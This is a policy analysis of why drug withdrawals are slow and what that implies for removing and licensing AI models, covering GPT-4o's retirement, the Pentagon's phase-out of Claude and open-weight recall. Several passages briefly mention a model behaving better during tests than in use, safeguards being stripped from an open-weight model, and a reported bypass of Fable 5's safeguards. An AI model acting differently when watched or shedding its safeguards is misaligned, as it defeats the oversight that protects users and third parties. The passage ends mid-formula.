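Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, searched World Health Organization lists, regulators' websites and textbooks for medicines withdrawn in any country because of suspected side effects. They found 462, with a median of six years between the first published report of the side effect and the first withdrawal anywhere. For drugs launched after 1960 the median was three years, but a quarter took eight years or more.

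The results were similar for the most serious cases. *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2015) examined 95 drugs withdrawn because of deaths. Of the 81 launched after 1950, 31 were withdrawn within a year of the first reported death, but 38 took more than two years.

Both samples include only drugs that at least one country eventually withdrew, so they miss harmful drugs that are still on sale everywhere. This makes the delays look shorter than they are. On the other hand, both studies measure the delay from the first published report, when nobody could have known whether the suspicion was right.

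Downing and colleagues avoided the first problem by following drugs forward from approval. They tracked all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010, for a median of 11.7 years, according to the abstract in PCOM Library's *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval*. The FDA or the manufacturer took new safety action on 71 of them, and the first action came a median of 4.2 years after approval. Of the 123 actions, 61 were boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a label), 59 were safety announcements, and only 3 were withdrawals. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* covered 52 cancer drugs approved between 2011 and 2020 and found later safety actions on 36 of them, but only two safety withdrawals. Withdrawal is therefore an unusual response, even when a serious problem appears.

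### The slow arrival of evidence

For drugs launched after 1960, Onakpoya and colleagues found a median of four years between launch and the first report of the side effect that eventually led to their withdrawal. *Drug Safety* (2006), a report by the GAO, Congress's audit office, explains why harm takes so long to detect. Trials before approval usually enrol too few people, for too short a time, to reveal rare or slow side effects. After approval, the FDA relies heavily on reports of individual cases. It receives more than 400,000 a year, but they can't show how often a side effect happens.

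Evidence that a drug doesn't work comes more slowly still, because getting it nearly always takes a trial. Tibau, Scheffer Cliff and colleagues (2025), in *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval*, examined all 167 cancer uses that received accelerated approval from 1992 to 2022. By August 2024, 31 of those approvals had ended, after a median of 3.8 years. The median was also 3.8 years where the confirmatory trial was under way at approval, but 7.3 years where it was not. FDA staff had reported the same two figures in The Cancer Letter (2022). The drugs in the two groups may have differed in other ways, and the times varied a lot within each group, but starting the trial late probably made a difference.

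Another study of cancer drugs separates the wait for evidence from the wait for action. According to The ASCO Post's *Patterns in Oncology Drug Use After Accelerated Approval Is Withdrawn*, negative trial results came 12 to 113 months after approval, and withdrawal came 1 to 47 months after those results. The wait for evidence usually contributed more to the delay.

Many of these trials finish late. In *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) counted 278 accelerated approvals from 1992 through 2021, of which 104 still had unfinished trials. For 35 of those 104, at least one trial had passed its original completion date by May 2022, and four were between five and nearly twelve years late. The public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid spent more than $18 billion in four years on the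 drugs with late trials.

Some of this delay begins with the FDA. *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency* (Herder, 2023) recounts that when the FDA approved the leukaemia drug Mylotarg in May 2000, it required a confirmatory trial but left the design to the sponsor. The trial started in 2004 and ended early, after it showed no benefit and some patients died from the drug's toxicity. Pfizer withdrew Mylotarg in 2010. Herder partly blames the fees that companies pay the FDA, which come with deadlines for reviewing new applications. After approving one drug, a reviewer has to move on to the next, and nobody faces a similar deadline for settling the details of the follow-up trial.

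Withdrawal seems to be getting faster. *Trends in time to withdrawal and full approval* (2025) reports that the median time to withdrawal for cancer uses fell from 9.5 years in 1992–2013 to 3.2 years in 2014–2024. These figures may overstate the fall, since a recently approved drug that will take ten years to withdraw is not yet in the data.

### The sponsor's control of the data

The company that sells a drug usually runs the trials and sees the results first. Upjohn kept unfavourable Panalba studies in its files, the main Vioxx paper left out three heart attacks, and the FDA learned of the first Tavneos analysis five and a half years after ChemoCentryx saw it.

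It is hard to say how common this is, because nobody can count results that stay hidden. Onakpoya and colleagues describe one drug, dithiazanine iodide, for which journals reported only two of eight deaths and the other six appeared in a company brochure. But they found that doctors had written 76% of the published reports of deaths in their sample. A company can't easily suppress news of a strange and sudden death, but it has much more control over evidence that comes only from comparing large groups, such as evidence that a drug modestly raises the risk of heart attack or doesn't work.

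Companies more often cause delay by not producing the data at all. *Reputation, Gatekeeping, and the Politics of Post-Marketing Drug Regulation*, by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter (2006), reports that as of September 2004 they had not started 68% of the 1,191 studies they had promised to do after approval. Before approval, by contrast, they respond to FDA requests "quickly and completely". Some of the studies may not have been due yet, but a more recent analysis, reported by HCPLive, found that most confirmatory trials missed their agreed completion dates and that manufacturers "face few consequences for delays".

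### The burden of proof after approval

The sponsor formally carries the burden of proof throughout, but after approval, doubt about the drug is no longer enough to keep it off the market. Someone at the FDA has to decide that the new evidence is strong enough to act on before the agency withdraws it, and that never happened with Vioxx.

GAO found that the FDA had no established criteria for which safety action to take, or when. In one of GAO's case studies, the FDA began strengthening the label of Propulsid, a heartburn drug with cardiovascular side effects, in 1995. Some FDA staff wanted to propose withdrawal in 1997, but the agency chose further label changes. The manufacturer took Propulsid off the market in March 2000, before a planned advisory committee meeting. Several FDA staff said afterwards that the label changes had mostly failed to reduce the number of people with these side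 effects.

However, regulators don't always wait for strong proof. For 71% of the 462 medicines that Onakpoya and colleagues studied, case reports were the best evidence before the withdrawal. A randomized trial or systematic review supported only 7% of the withdrawals. Case reports can be enough for a harm as distinctive as phenformin's, so the burden of proof probably delays withdrawal most for drugs like Vioxx or Makena. The share of withdrawals based on case reports has fallen to 35% among drugs launched since 2000, though that is only 9 of 26 drugs.

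### Revenue during the dispute

Amgen sold $459 million of Tavneos in 2025, or about $38 million a month, according to BioSpace's *Amgen Will Not Heed FDA Request To Withdraw Rare Disease Drug Tavneos*. At that rate, the drug would have brought in roughly another $400 million between the FDA's request to withdraw it and early December 2026, more than ten months later.

A company deciding whether to contest a withdrawal can compare this income with what the fight costs:

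gain from delay = months of delay × monthly sales × profit margin − legal costs − added liability

If Amgen keeps half of its Tavneos sales as profit, each month of delay is worth about $19 million. A full contest costing $20 million in lawyers and experts would pay for itself in about a month, even if Amgen were certain to lose. The profit share and the legal cost are both guesses, but the result isn't very sensitive to them.

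Sales may fall during the dispute. *Exposure to US Cancer Drugs With Lack of Confirmed Benefit* followed 4,342 patients with five kinds of cancer for which the FDA had granted accelerated approvals that later ended. The drugs made up 35.5% of new treatments before the negative trial results were released, and 15.7% between their release and the withdrawals. A company can therefore lose more than half of its new patients and still have a good reason to keep the rest.

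Liability can outweigh every other factor in a company's decision. Merck withdrew Vioxx, which sold far more than Tavneos, when every further heart attack could have led to a lawsuit. A drug that just doesn't work, as the FDA concluded about Makena, creates much less liability, so companies probably have the strongest incentive to delay when a drug is ineffective.

The larger studies don't compare the sales of drugs that sponsors fought to keep with the sales of drugs they gave up, so the argument for this cause relies mainly on sponsors' incentives. Money may not be Amgen's main motive. Tavneos brought in only about 1.2% of Amgen's revenue, and the company may believe that the drug works.

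### Hearing rights

A sponsor can delay withdrawal by requesting a hearing or an appeal. This stage lasted 7.5 to 30 months in the three contested accelerated approvals, and it has lasted ten years for the Concerta generics.

But only two of the 31 withdrawals that Tibau and colleagues studied needed a formal hearing or appeal. In the other 29, hearing rights could have delayed withdrawal only indirectly, by making the FDA slower to start a case or more patient in negotiations.

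Some evidence suggests that they do. Herder drew on interviews with 23 senior FDA officials. One called the Avastin case "Armageddon" and said companies see an accelerated approval as "a vested right". Herder concludes that the FDA has since preferred to give sponsors several chances to withdraw voluntarily and to treat a public hearing as a last resort.

The FDA also made these hearings slower than the law required. Its rules for accelerated approvals did not require a strict separation between the staff arguing for withdrawal and the officials deciding the case. The agency imposed the separation anyway for Avastin and Makena, to make the decisions independent and transparent. This made the results easier to defend but took considerable staff time.

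### Organised patients and doctors

An official told Herder that a drug on the market acquires a "huge and vocal constituency". The official said this can be a bigger problem than getting the trial done, because it may leave the FDA unable to use the result. Upjohn collected almost 3,500 letters supporting Panalba, and the main American society of obstetricians continued to support Makena after its trial failed. Before the Avastin hearing, the FDA received more than 400 submissions from patients, families and others.

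The agency still withdrew Avastin's breast cancer approval 11 months after proposing to. If patient pressure causes long delays, it probably does so earlier, when officials decide whether to start a case. This is hard to test because nobody records the cases that officials decide not to start.

Professional societies can make doctors seem more attached to failed drugs than they are. The ASCO Post reports that use of the cancer drug atezolizumab for breast cancer rose by 16 patients per million before its negative trial results and fell by 28 per million afterwards. Many doctors, then, stop prescribing a drug before the regulator acts. The most determined supporters of a failed drug tend to be patients with no good alternative.

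### The regulator's reluctance to disown its decision

After Vioxx, David Graham complained that the office that approved a drug also decided whether to act against it. Carpenter includes this complaint in a broader argument about the FDA's reputation. The agency depends on public trust in its judgement, and most of its power comes from controlling which drugs reach the market. Carpenter considers the approving office's stake in its own past decisions a conflict of interest as powerful as industry money. He also cites John Nestor, an FDA medical reviewer who told Congress as early as 1963 that colleagues resisted reappraising past decisions.

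The agency's structure in 2005 fits his account. According to GAO, the approving office had 715 staff and spent $110.6 million that year, while the drug safety office had 106 staff and spent $26.9 million. The safety office and its predecessors had gone through eight directors in ten years.

GAO's case studies are more ambiguous. In 2002, safety staff recommended withdrawing Arava, an arthritis drug, because of liver damage, and the division that had approved it did not let them present their analysis to the advisory committee. The division may have been protecting its own decision, or it may just have thought the analysis was poor, since senior managers in the safety office also disagreed with the recommendation. Arava stayed on sale with stronger warnings.

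Carpenter calls his claim "perhaps audacious" and "certainly difficult to prove". Reputation can also favour withdrawal, since an agency known for protecting patients looks bad if it leaves a dangerous drug on the market. And the FDA has sometimes looked for its own mistakes. CenterWatch's *Postmarket Trial Failures Lead Some Sponsors to Withdraw Cancer Drugs* describes how Roche gave up the bladder cancer use of Tecentriq during a review of accelerated approvals whose trials had failed. Half of the accelerated approvals withdrawn in the programme's first 30 years ended after January 2021, according to HHS OIG. This burst of withdrawals shows that the agency can overcome its reluctance, but also suggests that the agency could have ended some of those approvals earlier.

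### Sponsors that leave when asked

Sponsors rarely fight withdrawal, which is the strongest evidence against treating it as a legal battle. Between 2000 and early 2006, ten drugs left the US market for safety reasons, and GAO found that the sponsors had withdrawn all of them voluntarily. Some left quickly, such as Tysabri, a multiple sclerosis drug whose maker stopped selling it about three months after approval.

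Even voluntary withdrawals can be slow. Pfizer withdrew Mylotarg ten years after its approval, and Propulsid left the market about five years after its first label change. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* found that 23 withdrawn US cancer uses had kept their approval for an average of five years (range 1.3 to 10.1). If nearly all of these sponsors withdrew without a hearing, most of that time must have gone on waiting for evidence and deciding what to do about it.

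### The case for going slowly

Some delay is useful because early warnings are often wrong, or at least never confirmed. Onakpoya and colleagues cite a review of 63 suspected side effects that medical journals reported in 1997. Researchers never investigated 52 of them in detail, and controlled studies supported the suspected link in only three. A regulator that withdrew a drug after every such report would remove many useful medicines. Regulators also often disagree about the same drug. Of the 462 medicines in the larger study, 179 left the market in just one country.

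Withdrawing a drug can take an effective treatment away from patients, as with Lotronex. Glaxo Wellcome's drug treated women with irritable bowel syndrome whose main symptom was diarrhoea, and it relieved pain and urgency in two trials with 1,273 women. The FDA approved it in February 2000. By 10 November, the agency had reviewed 70 serious cases of reduced blood flow to the bowel or severe constipation, according to its *Questions and Answers LOTRONEX (LOW-trah-nex) Tablets*. Ten of these patients needed surgery and three died. No one could predict which patients would be affected.

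Glaxo withdrew the drug that month. In *Letter Regarding Lotronex from Dr. Janet Woodcock* (2000), Woodcock, then the head of CDER, wrote that the FDA had offered to keep it on sale under restricted distribution so that severely affected patients could still get it, but the company chose to withdraw it completely. Thousands of patients protested, and many said nothing else had helped them, according to California Healthline's *FDA Allows Irritable Bowel Syndrome Drug Lotronex to Return to Market*.

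Lotronex returned in June 2002 under restrictions. It was the first drug the FDA had let back on the market after a safety withdrawal, and an FDA official said there had been "a lot of pressure not to do it", according to BioCentury's *FDA finds a way for Lotronex* (2002). Doctors later had to enrol in a special programme, and patients had to sign a form acknowledging the risks. The FDA loosened these rules in 2016 and has since dropped the programme. The FDA's *Lotronex (alosetron hydrochloride) Information* says reports of the two complications have been stable since 2002, though fewer patients now take the drug.

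Tysabri's manufacturer stopped selling it in February 2005, after three patients in its trials developed PML, a serious viral brain infection. Katz, of the FDA's neurology division, later noted that sales stopped before anyone had verified the link. The company then searched its trial records for other possible cases and found none. According to slides published by the National Academies, patients who knew the drug could kill them still wanted it back, and the advisory committee unanimously agreed. FDAnews (2006) reported that the FDA expected more deaths but approved the drug's return in June 2006, mainly for people whom other treatments had failed and only through certified providers who enrolled each patient.

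Patients went without Lotronex for about 19 months and Tysabri for about 15. That is long enough for some people with multiple sclerosis, which Tysabri treats, to suffer permanent damage. Mylotarg came back in 2017, seven years after its withdrawal, when new trials had shown that a lower dose helped patients live longer. A drug may also never come back, because the FDA can't force a company to sell it or to pay for the trials it would need.

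These are good reasons to be careful about withdrawing a drug, but they don't justify slow hearings. The makers of Lotronex and Tysabri decided to stop selling them, so no hearing would have protected the patients who used them. In both cases, restricted access was the useful alternative. Tysabri's history also suggests that a quick halt does less harm when the company and the regulator immediately start working out whether the drug can return.

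### Which causes explain the most delay

The ranking below is for withdrawals in general, including the majority that sponsors don't contest.

| Rank | Cause | Delay it seems to explain | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Slow arrival of evidence | One to nine years after approval, in one study of cancer drugs | High |
| 2 | Sponsor's control of the data | Often months or years, through late trials; more than five years for Tavneos | Moderate |
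| 3 | Burden of proof after approval | Much of the one to two years between trial results and a proposal in the contested accelerated approvals | Moderate |
| 4 | Revenue during the dispute | The motive for most long contests, and perhaps for slow negotiations | Low to moderate |
| 5 | Hearing rights | Seven and a half months to ten years in contested cases; little direct delay in the rest | High |
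| 6 | Regulator's reluctance | Unknown | Low |
| 7 | Organised patients and doctors | Unknown, and probably large for only a few drugs | Low |

Slow evidence is fairly secure in first place because several studies with different designs point to it. But evidence also comes late when companies start trials late and the FDA lets them, so some of the delay in the first row belongs in the second.

The order of the other causes is much less certain. The burden of proof, the FDA's reluctance and pressure from patients all act in the same months, between the first bad results and a formal proposal, and no study has separated their effects. If officials often cite doubts about the evidence to avoid an embarrassing decision, the FDA's reluctance could rank third or even second.

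The ranking also changes when a profitable drug has an ordinary approval and a sponsor determined to keep it. The FDA had its main evidence against the Concerta generics by November 2014, and nearly all the delay since then has come from the hearing process and the agency's failure to move it along.

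## Which lessons carry over from drugs to AI models

Daniel Carpenter, who studied the FDA's reluctance to reverse its own decisions, has also asked whether the agency's methods would suit AI. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) concluded that the conditions for effective approval regulation of frontier models might not exist yet. They use "approval regulation" to mean a system in which a company must test its product and a regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead.

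This works for drugs because the FDA can identify the product and the company, check that the company is running its trials, and measure most of the likely harms with established methods. Carpenter and Ezell think all three tasks are harder for AI.

### Where drug-style approval fits AI badly

A drug is a particular molecule, the same for every patient, but an AI model is harder to define as a product. There is no agreed measure of how risky a general-purpose model is, so a legal definition will probably cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. Developers and customers also keep changing models, by training them further or connecting them to other software. Each change can alter the risk, and it is unclear when a changed model counts as a new one. The FDA can pool the experience of thousands of patients on one molecule. An AI regulator would have weaker evidence, because reports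 about many variants of a model may not concern the same product.

Withdrawal avoids part of this problem because it applies to a named model already on the market. The Commerce Department had no trouble identifying Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. But a developer could retrain a withdrawn model slightly and release it under a new name. The FDA's notices cover identical, related and similar drugs, and "similar" is hard to define for models.

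The company that deploys a model is often not the one that built it. The deployer may add or remove safeguards, but it usually lacks the expertise and inside information to test the changed model as thoroughly as the developer could.

Carpenter and Ezell also describe two kinds of uncertainty about harm. Sometimes regulators can list the possible harms but can't estimate their probabilities, and sometimes they can't even list them. Drug reviewers, for example, know to look for liver damage and have good ways to estimate how often it will happen. AI developers rely heavily on red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, but testers mostly look for problems they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the stress tests of financial institutions before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a large enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better during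 tests than in use.

An AI model can also harm people who have never used it, including people in other countries, whereas a drug mostly harms the people who take it. Even an unreleased model is a risk because someone could steal it and run it, while a drug that fails in trials usually goes unused. The potential harm to non-users weakens the argument, made by Makena's defenders, that users should be free to accept a doubtful product's risks for themselves. For example, a programmer who likes a model with strong hacking skills can't accept the risk on behalf of a hospital that someone else uses it to attack.

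Carpenter and Ezell see two main obstacles to an FDA for AI. AI evaluation lacks the large samples and well-defined risks that drug regulators work with, and enforcement is difficult even for the FDA. Five years after the FDA approved a group of drugs in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to run further studies. US agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, and there is no comparable oversight of AI developers. However, training a frontier model takes so much computing power that regulators could probably detect it through the data centres involved.

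### What they think regulators could keep

Carpenter and Ezell remain open to licensing and think regulators could overcome many of these obstacles through experience, as the FDA did over most of a century. They suggest that lighter rules for AI, such as registration and incident reporting, could come first and help develop the standard measures a licence would need. Their main reservation is that a catastrophe might happen before regulators have learned enough.

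The FDA's history supports starting with removal, because it shows that a government can have the power to remove drugs long before it has a working approval system. The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 let the government inspect drugs and remove them from the market, but did not let it block new ones. The government gained that power in the 1930s.

Carpenter and Ezell also point out that drug companies earn more from their newest products than from older ones. Even a very profitable company has to stay on good terms with the regulator, because it will need approval for its next drug. This incentive could be stronger in AI, where developers release new models every few months. A developer might give up an old model fairly easily if fighting to keep it could delay the next one.

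### The features that decide how a withdrawal goes

Carpenter and Ezell write mainly about approval. For withdrawal, the most important distinction is between hosted models, which run on servers that the developer or a cloud partner controls, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

| | Drug | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the product | The company, then pharmacies and patients | The developer and its cloud partners | Everyone who has a copy |
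| Speed of removal after an order | Shipments stop at once, but pharmacies and patients may use up their stock | Hours | No definite end |
| Copies that survive | Leftover stock and compounded versions | Stolen weights, and models trained on the original's answers | Downloads and renamed derivatives |
| Substitutes | Sometimes none | Usually an older or rival model | Usually another model, or a copy of the same one |
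| How harm comes to light | Trials and doctors' reports | Repeated testing, and usage records that the developer holds | Testing by anyone, but no central record of use |
| Updates | Rare | Frequent and sometimes unannounced | Anyone can make them, and old versions remain |
| Who depends on it | Patients and their doctors | Individuals, businesses and the software they build on it | Businesses and the products they build on it |

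AI models are replaced so quickly that a case as slow as a drug withdrawal could outlast the model. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o was available in ChatGPT for 641 days and was the default for 451 of them, longer than any model since the original. OpenAI launched its successor, GPT-5, in August 2025 and retired it from ChatGPT the following February (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*). In the Makena case, the stage from proposal to final order alone took 30 months. Many unsafe models would be gone before a case that long ended, but their successors might have the same fault.

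Frequent updates also give developers a remedy unavailable to drug companies, which can't alter tablets already in people's homes. OpenAI rolled back an April 2025 update that had made GPT-4o too flattering. In September 2025 it confirmed that ChatGPT could move a sensitive or emotional conversation to a model other than the one the user had chosen.

The same updates make long studies difficult. *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) covers users' reactions only in the first 48 hours after GPT-5's launch, because OpenAI kept changing the new model without a public version number. Settling whether Vioxx harmed the heart took a placebo trial lasting years. Nobody could run a comparable trial on a hosted model unless the developer agreed to keep one version unchanged.

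Short tests are much easier to run on AI models than on drugs. A tester can give a model the same request thousands of times in a day, and Amazon reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards two days after the model's release. Such tests show what a model can do, but they don't measure how often using it harms people. If a chatbot slowly makes some of its users more isolated, the effect could take as long to detect as a drug's effect on the heart, and AI has no equivalent of the doctors who report side effects.

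### Cutting off a hosted model

A developer can take a hosted model offline within hours, as the June shutdown showed, but it can also retire a model only partly. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it initially left the model available to companies that had built it into their own software. Similarly, Avastin lost approval for one use but stayed on the market for others.

Some of a hosted model's abilities may also survive in other developers' imitations, which would keep working after the original was switched off. A report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) says federal investigations found that major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts to collect American models' answers and replicate their capabilities.

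For a hosted model, then, users' dependence is a bigger obstacle to withdrawal than technology. The best evidence comes from the retirement of GPT-4o and the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, though no regulator ordered either on safety grounds.

### The removal and return of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI announced the model's return after what Gizmodo called "a disastrous 72 hours" (quoted in Language Log's *Large Language Pal restored*). It came back as an option for paying subscribers.

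*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. About 13% described relying on GPT-4o for work or other practical tasks, and 27% described an emotional attachment to it. Some users had spent a long time learning the model's quirks and building their work around them. Posts that complained about losing the choice of model were more likely to use the language of rights. This suggests OpenAI could have avoided some of the anger by giving notice and keeping both models available for a while.

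In Naito's smaller sample of 150 posts, 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English posts showed attachment. Naito argues that once many people are attached to a model, developers and regulators are less able to change it, even for safety reasons. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) mentions a researcher who considers the attachment a safety concern in itself, because it can lead people to oppose a model's retirement.

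These studies can't show how common such feelings were. The posts in Lai's study came from only 381 accounts, and people who post under a protest hashtag are not typical users.

The second time, OpenAI went through with the removal despite users' objections. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) gave about two weeks' notice that it would retire GPT-4o, and it did so on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, but that figure may understate demand, since people without a paid plan could not choose it. Wu collected 61,846 #keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that posting peaked around the final retirement. In 28% of the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, the reason was that nothing else was equivalent.

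The protests kept GPT-4o available for another six months. OpenAI said it used the time to improve the personality of its newer models and offer more control over their style. By then some people considered GPT-4o dangerously sycophantic, according to Engadget's *OpenAI has officially retired the controversial GPT-4o model*. But OpenAI had not removed it for safety reasons in August. Users might have accepted a safety decision more readily, or they might have reacted like the patients who wanted Lotronex back despite knowing its dangers.

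### The Pentagon's seven-month phase-out

Anthropic's Claude models were more deeply built into the Pentagon's work than GPT-4o was into most users' lives. After the dispute over autonomous weapons and surveillance, President Trump told most federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products immediately. PBS reported that he gave the Pentagon six months because the technology was already embedded in military platforms. The supply chain designation followed on 3 March 2026.

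The Pentagon was a customer here, and dropping a supplier is different from revoking a licence. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the California judge who ruled against the Pentagon still left the military free to stop using Claude.

Two weeks into the phase-out, staff and contractors described their resistance in a Reuters report carried by WDEZ. Many thought Claude was better than the alternatives. Some replaced it as slowly as they could, and one federal agency planned to delay because it expected the two sides to settle. An official said staff had gone back to doing some data searches by hand in Excel. Palantir, which makes the Maven software that the military uses for intelligence analysis and targeting, would have to replace Claude and rebuild parts of the program. Joe Saunders, the head of another contractor, estimated that certifying a replacement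 for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months.

The Pentagon's whole move away from Anthropic's tools took about seven months. On 10 September its technology chief, Emil Michael, said that about 90% of the classified work had moved and that Maven had switched "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). By early October the Pentagon had stopped using the tools, according to Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), a Spanish version of a BBC story.

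It is less clear what damage the move did. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said that it had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better. Both men had reasons to play down any damage, and no one seems to have measured it independently.

The Pentagon also had advantages that a regulator might lack. Its leaders wanted to drop Claude, rival companies were eager to replace it, and Anthropic's chief executive said he wanted a smooth transition. If a whole class of models shared a dangerous flaw, customers might have no acceptable substitute. Claude stayed in use while the Pentagon worked to replace it. That was tolerable in a dispute over contract terms, but a dangerous model could do a lot of harm in seven months, which is more than twice as long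 as phenformin's users got to change treatment.

### Open weights and the problem of recall

The developer of an open-weight model can take down its official download page but can't delete copies that other people have made. Safeguards don't solve this problem either. The House report says that users can remove them from a model by the Chinese company Zhipu for a few thousand dollars in computing costs. US government scientists called this model the most capable at cyberattacks of any open-weight model so far.

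A withdrawn drug can also remain available for a while, as leftover stock or in compounded versions. But the stock runs out or expires, and making more takes ingredients and equipment. Model weights don't expire, and copying them costs almost nothing.

Copies can also be hard to recognise, because people can adapt and rename an open-weight model and build it into other products without saying where it came from. Slashdot reported that the coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Kimi, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. A regulator issuing an order against Kimi would need to know about this connection and decide whether the order also covered Composer 2.

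A ban could still stop law-abiding companies from using an open-weight model, and many of them use such models. Airbnb's chief executive said in 2025 that the company was "relying a lot" on Alibaba's Qwen, according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). The Republican chairmen of two House committees then investigated Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor. In their report, published on 20 November 2026, they found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy because they were cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best models, and that much of this use was hard to track.

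*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) summarised the report as saying that removing these models would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. The chairmen's foreword, however, uses those terms for earlier technology, such as the Huawei and ZTE network equipment that Congress eventually paid $5 billion to replace. The chairmen fear that AI will follow the same pattern, but they say that tracing the models' derivatives is far harder than finding equipment and that replacing the models "can take months of work".

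The time the Pentagon needed was also closer to months. The chairmen were arguing for early action, so they had little reason to understate the difficulty. A company that knows which model it uses probably needs months to replace it. Finding every product that contains a derivative could take years, and nobody has tried it on a national scale.

A ban also would not stop people who already break the law. The House report describes breaches at several of South Korea's largest banks in September and October 2026. According to the public reports it cites, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool that ran on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

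### The causes of delay compared

The causes that slow drug withdrawals would affect AI in different ways. In the table, "weaker" means the cause would probably delay removing a model less than it delays withdrawing a drug.

| Cause of delay | Hosted model | Open-weight model | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow arrival of evidence | Weaker for flaws that testers can reproduce; equal or stronger for gradual harm to users | The same | Long studies of a model that stays unchanged |
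| Company's control of the data | Stronger | Weaker for test results; nobody holds full records of use | How often developers keep bad results to themselves |
| Burden of proof after approval | Stronger | Stronger | An agreed standard for unacceptable risk |
| Revenue during the dispute | Equal for a company's best model; weaker for older ones | Probably weaker | Sales and profits of individual models |
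| Hearing rights | Weaker under the powers used in June; a licensing law could change this | Untested | Any contested AI case that reached a ruling |
| Regulator's reluctance | Unknown, probably equal | Unknown, probably equal | A US agency that has approved a frontier model and later had doubts |
| Organised users | Stronger at first, but perhaps shorter | Weaker, since users can keep their copies | The removal of a popular model on safety grounds |

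Developers of hosted models have more control over the evidence than drug companies do. Doctors can report deaths and side effects without the drug company's permission. Outsiders can test a hosted model, but only its developer can see how millions of people are using it. With open weights, researchers can examine the model as closely as they like, but no one, including the developer, can see most of its use.

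The burden of proof would probably matter even more for AI than for drugs. In a drug case, trials can provide evidence that strengthens one side's case. If experts can't put a probability on the worst outcomes of an AI model, neither side can prove much about them. Whichever side has the burden of proof might then always lose, whether it is a developer that has to show its model is safe or a regulator that has to show it is dangerous.

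A company has less financial reason to defend an old model, because most of its users will move to the company's newer one and keep paying. It has more reason to defend its best model, since customers might leave for a competitor. Delay is also more valuable when a product has a short life. Avastin's makers gained 11 months by contesting the FDA's proposal, which is longer than GPT-5 lasted in ChatGPT. A developer that could keep selling its model during a case that long might lose and still earn nearly all the revenue the model would ever have brought in.

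In June the government had no earlier approval of its own to reverse. An agency that had licensed Fable 5 after months of review would be in the same position as the FDA's reviewers and might be just as slow to admit a mistake.

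## What the drug record implies for an AI licence

An agency that expects to be slow to revoke licences has a reason to be careful about granting them. In economists' studies of how careful it should be, the answer depends mostly on how long removal takes and on whether tests before release can find the danger.

### How strict the entry standard should be

*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) models approval and withdrawal as parts of one decision. In the model, a product is either good or bad for society, and at first nobody knows which. The regulator sums up the evidence in one number, *q*, the probability that the product is good. Before release, the company pays for tests, and each result moves *q* up or down. After release, evidence keeps arriving at no direct cost, but a bad product does damage in the meantime.

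The ideal policy has three cut-offs for *q*. The company should abandon the product if *q* falls to the lowest and release it if *q* reaches the highest. The cut-off for withdrawing it after release lies between them. A product can therefore have too little evidence to win approval today and still deserve to stay on sale, because sales keep producing evidence that may support it. Makena's sales instead delayed evidence by holding up its trial.

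Without regulation, the company in this model would release its product at once and never withdraw it, because it earns the same whether the product is good or bad. The regulator can make the company pay for harm, order it to withdraw the product, or require approval before release. The best mix depends on how much of a good product's benefit goes to people other than the company. If the company captures all of the benefit, full liability for harm is enough. High enough liability makes a company withdraw a bad product on its own, as may have happened with Vioxx. If other people get a large share of the benefit, as with a new vaccine, the regulator should drop liability and set the bars for both approval and withdrawal below their ideal levels, so that the company doesn't give up on testing too early.

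That result seems to favour a lenient AI licence, since a good AI system could benefit many people who never pay for it. But the model assumes that withdrawal costs nothing and happens as soon as *q* falls far enough. Henry and colleagues acknowledge that the FDA monitors drugs too weakly after approval to order timely withdrawals.

*Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2023) models a regulator that learns a product's true effect only after release, when undoing the release causes a loss *k*. The regulator reverses the release only if the remaining harm exceeds *k*, so it tolerates some mildly harmful products that it would have refused with better information. Ottaviani and Wickelgren prove that the regulator should block a product at the start only if its expected effect is harmful on balance and *k* is above a certain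 threshold. When *k* is small, even a product that looks slightly harmful is worth trying, because the regulator can learn its true effect and reverse the release if necessary.

An illustrative example with invented numbers shows how much the speed of removal can matter. A safe product yields a benefit of 1 a year for ten years, while an unsafe one costs 4 a year. The regulator detects the danger after two years, and removal takes *L* years more. If *p* is the chance that the product is safe, approval pays when

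10*p* > 4(2 + *L*)(1 − *p*)

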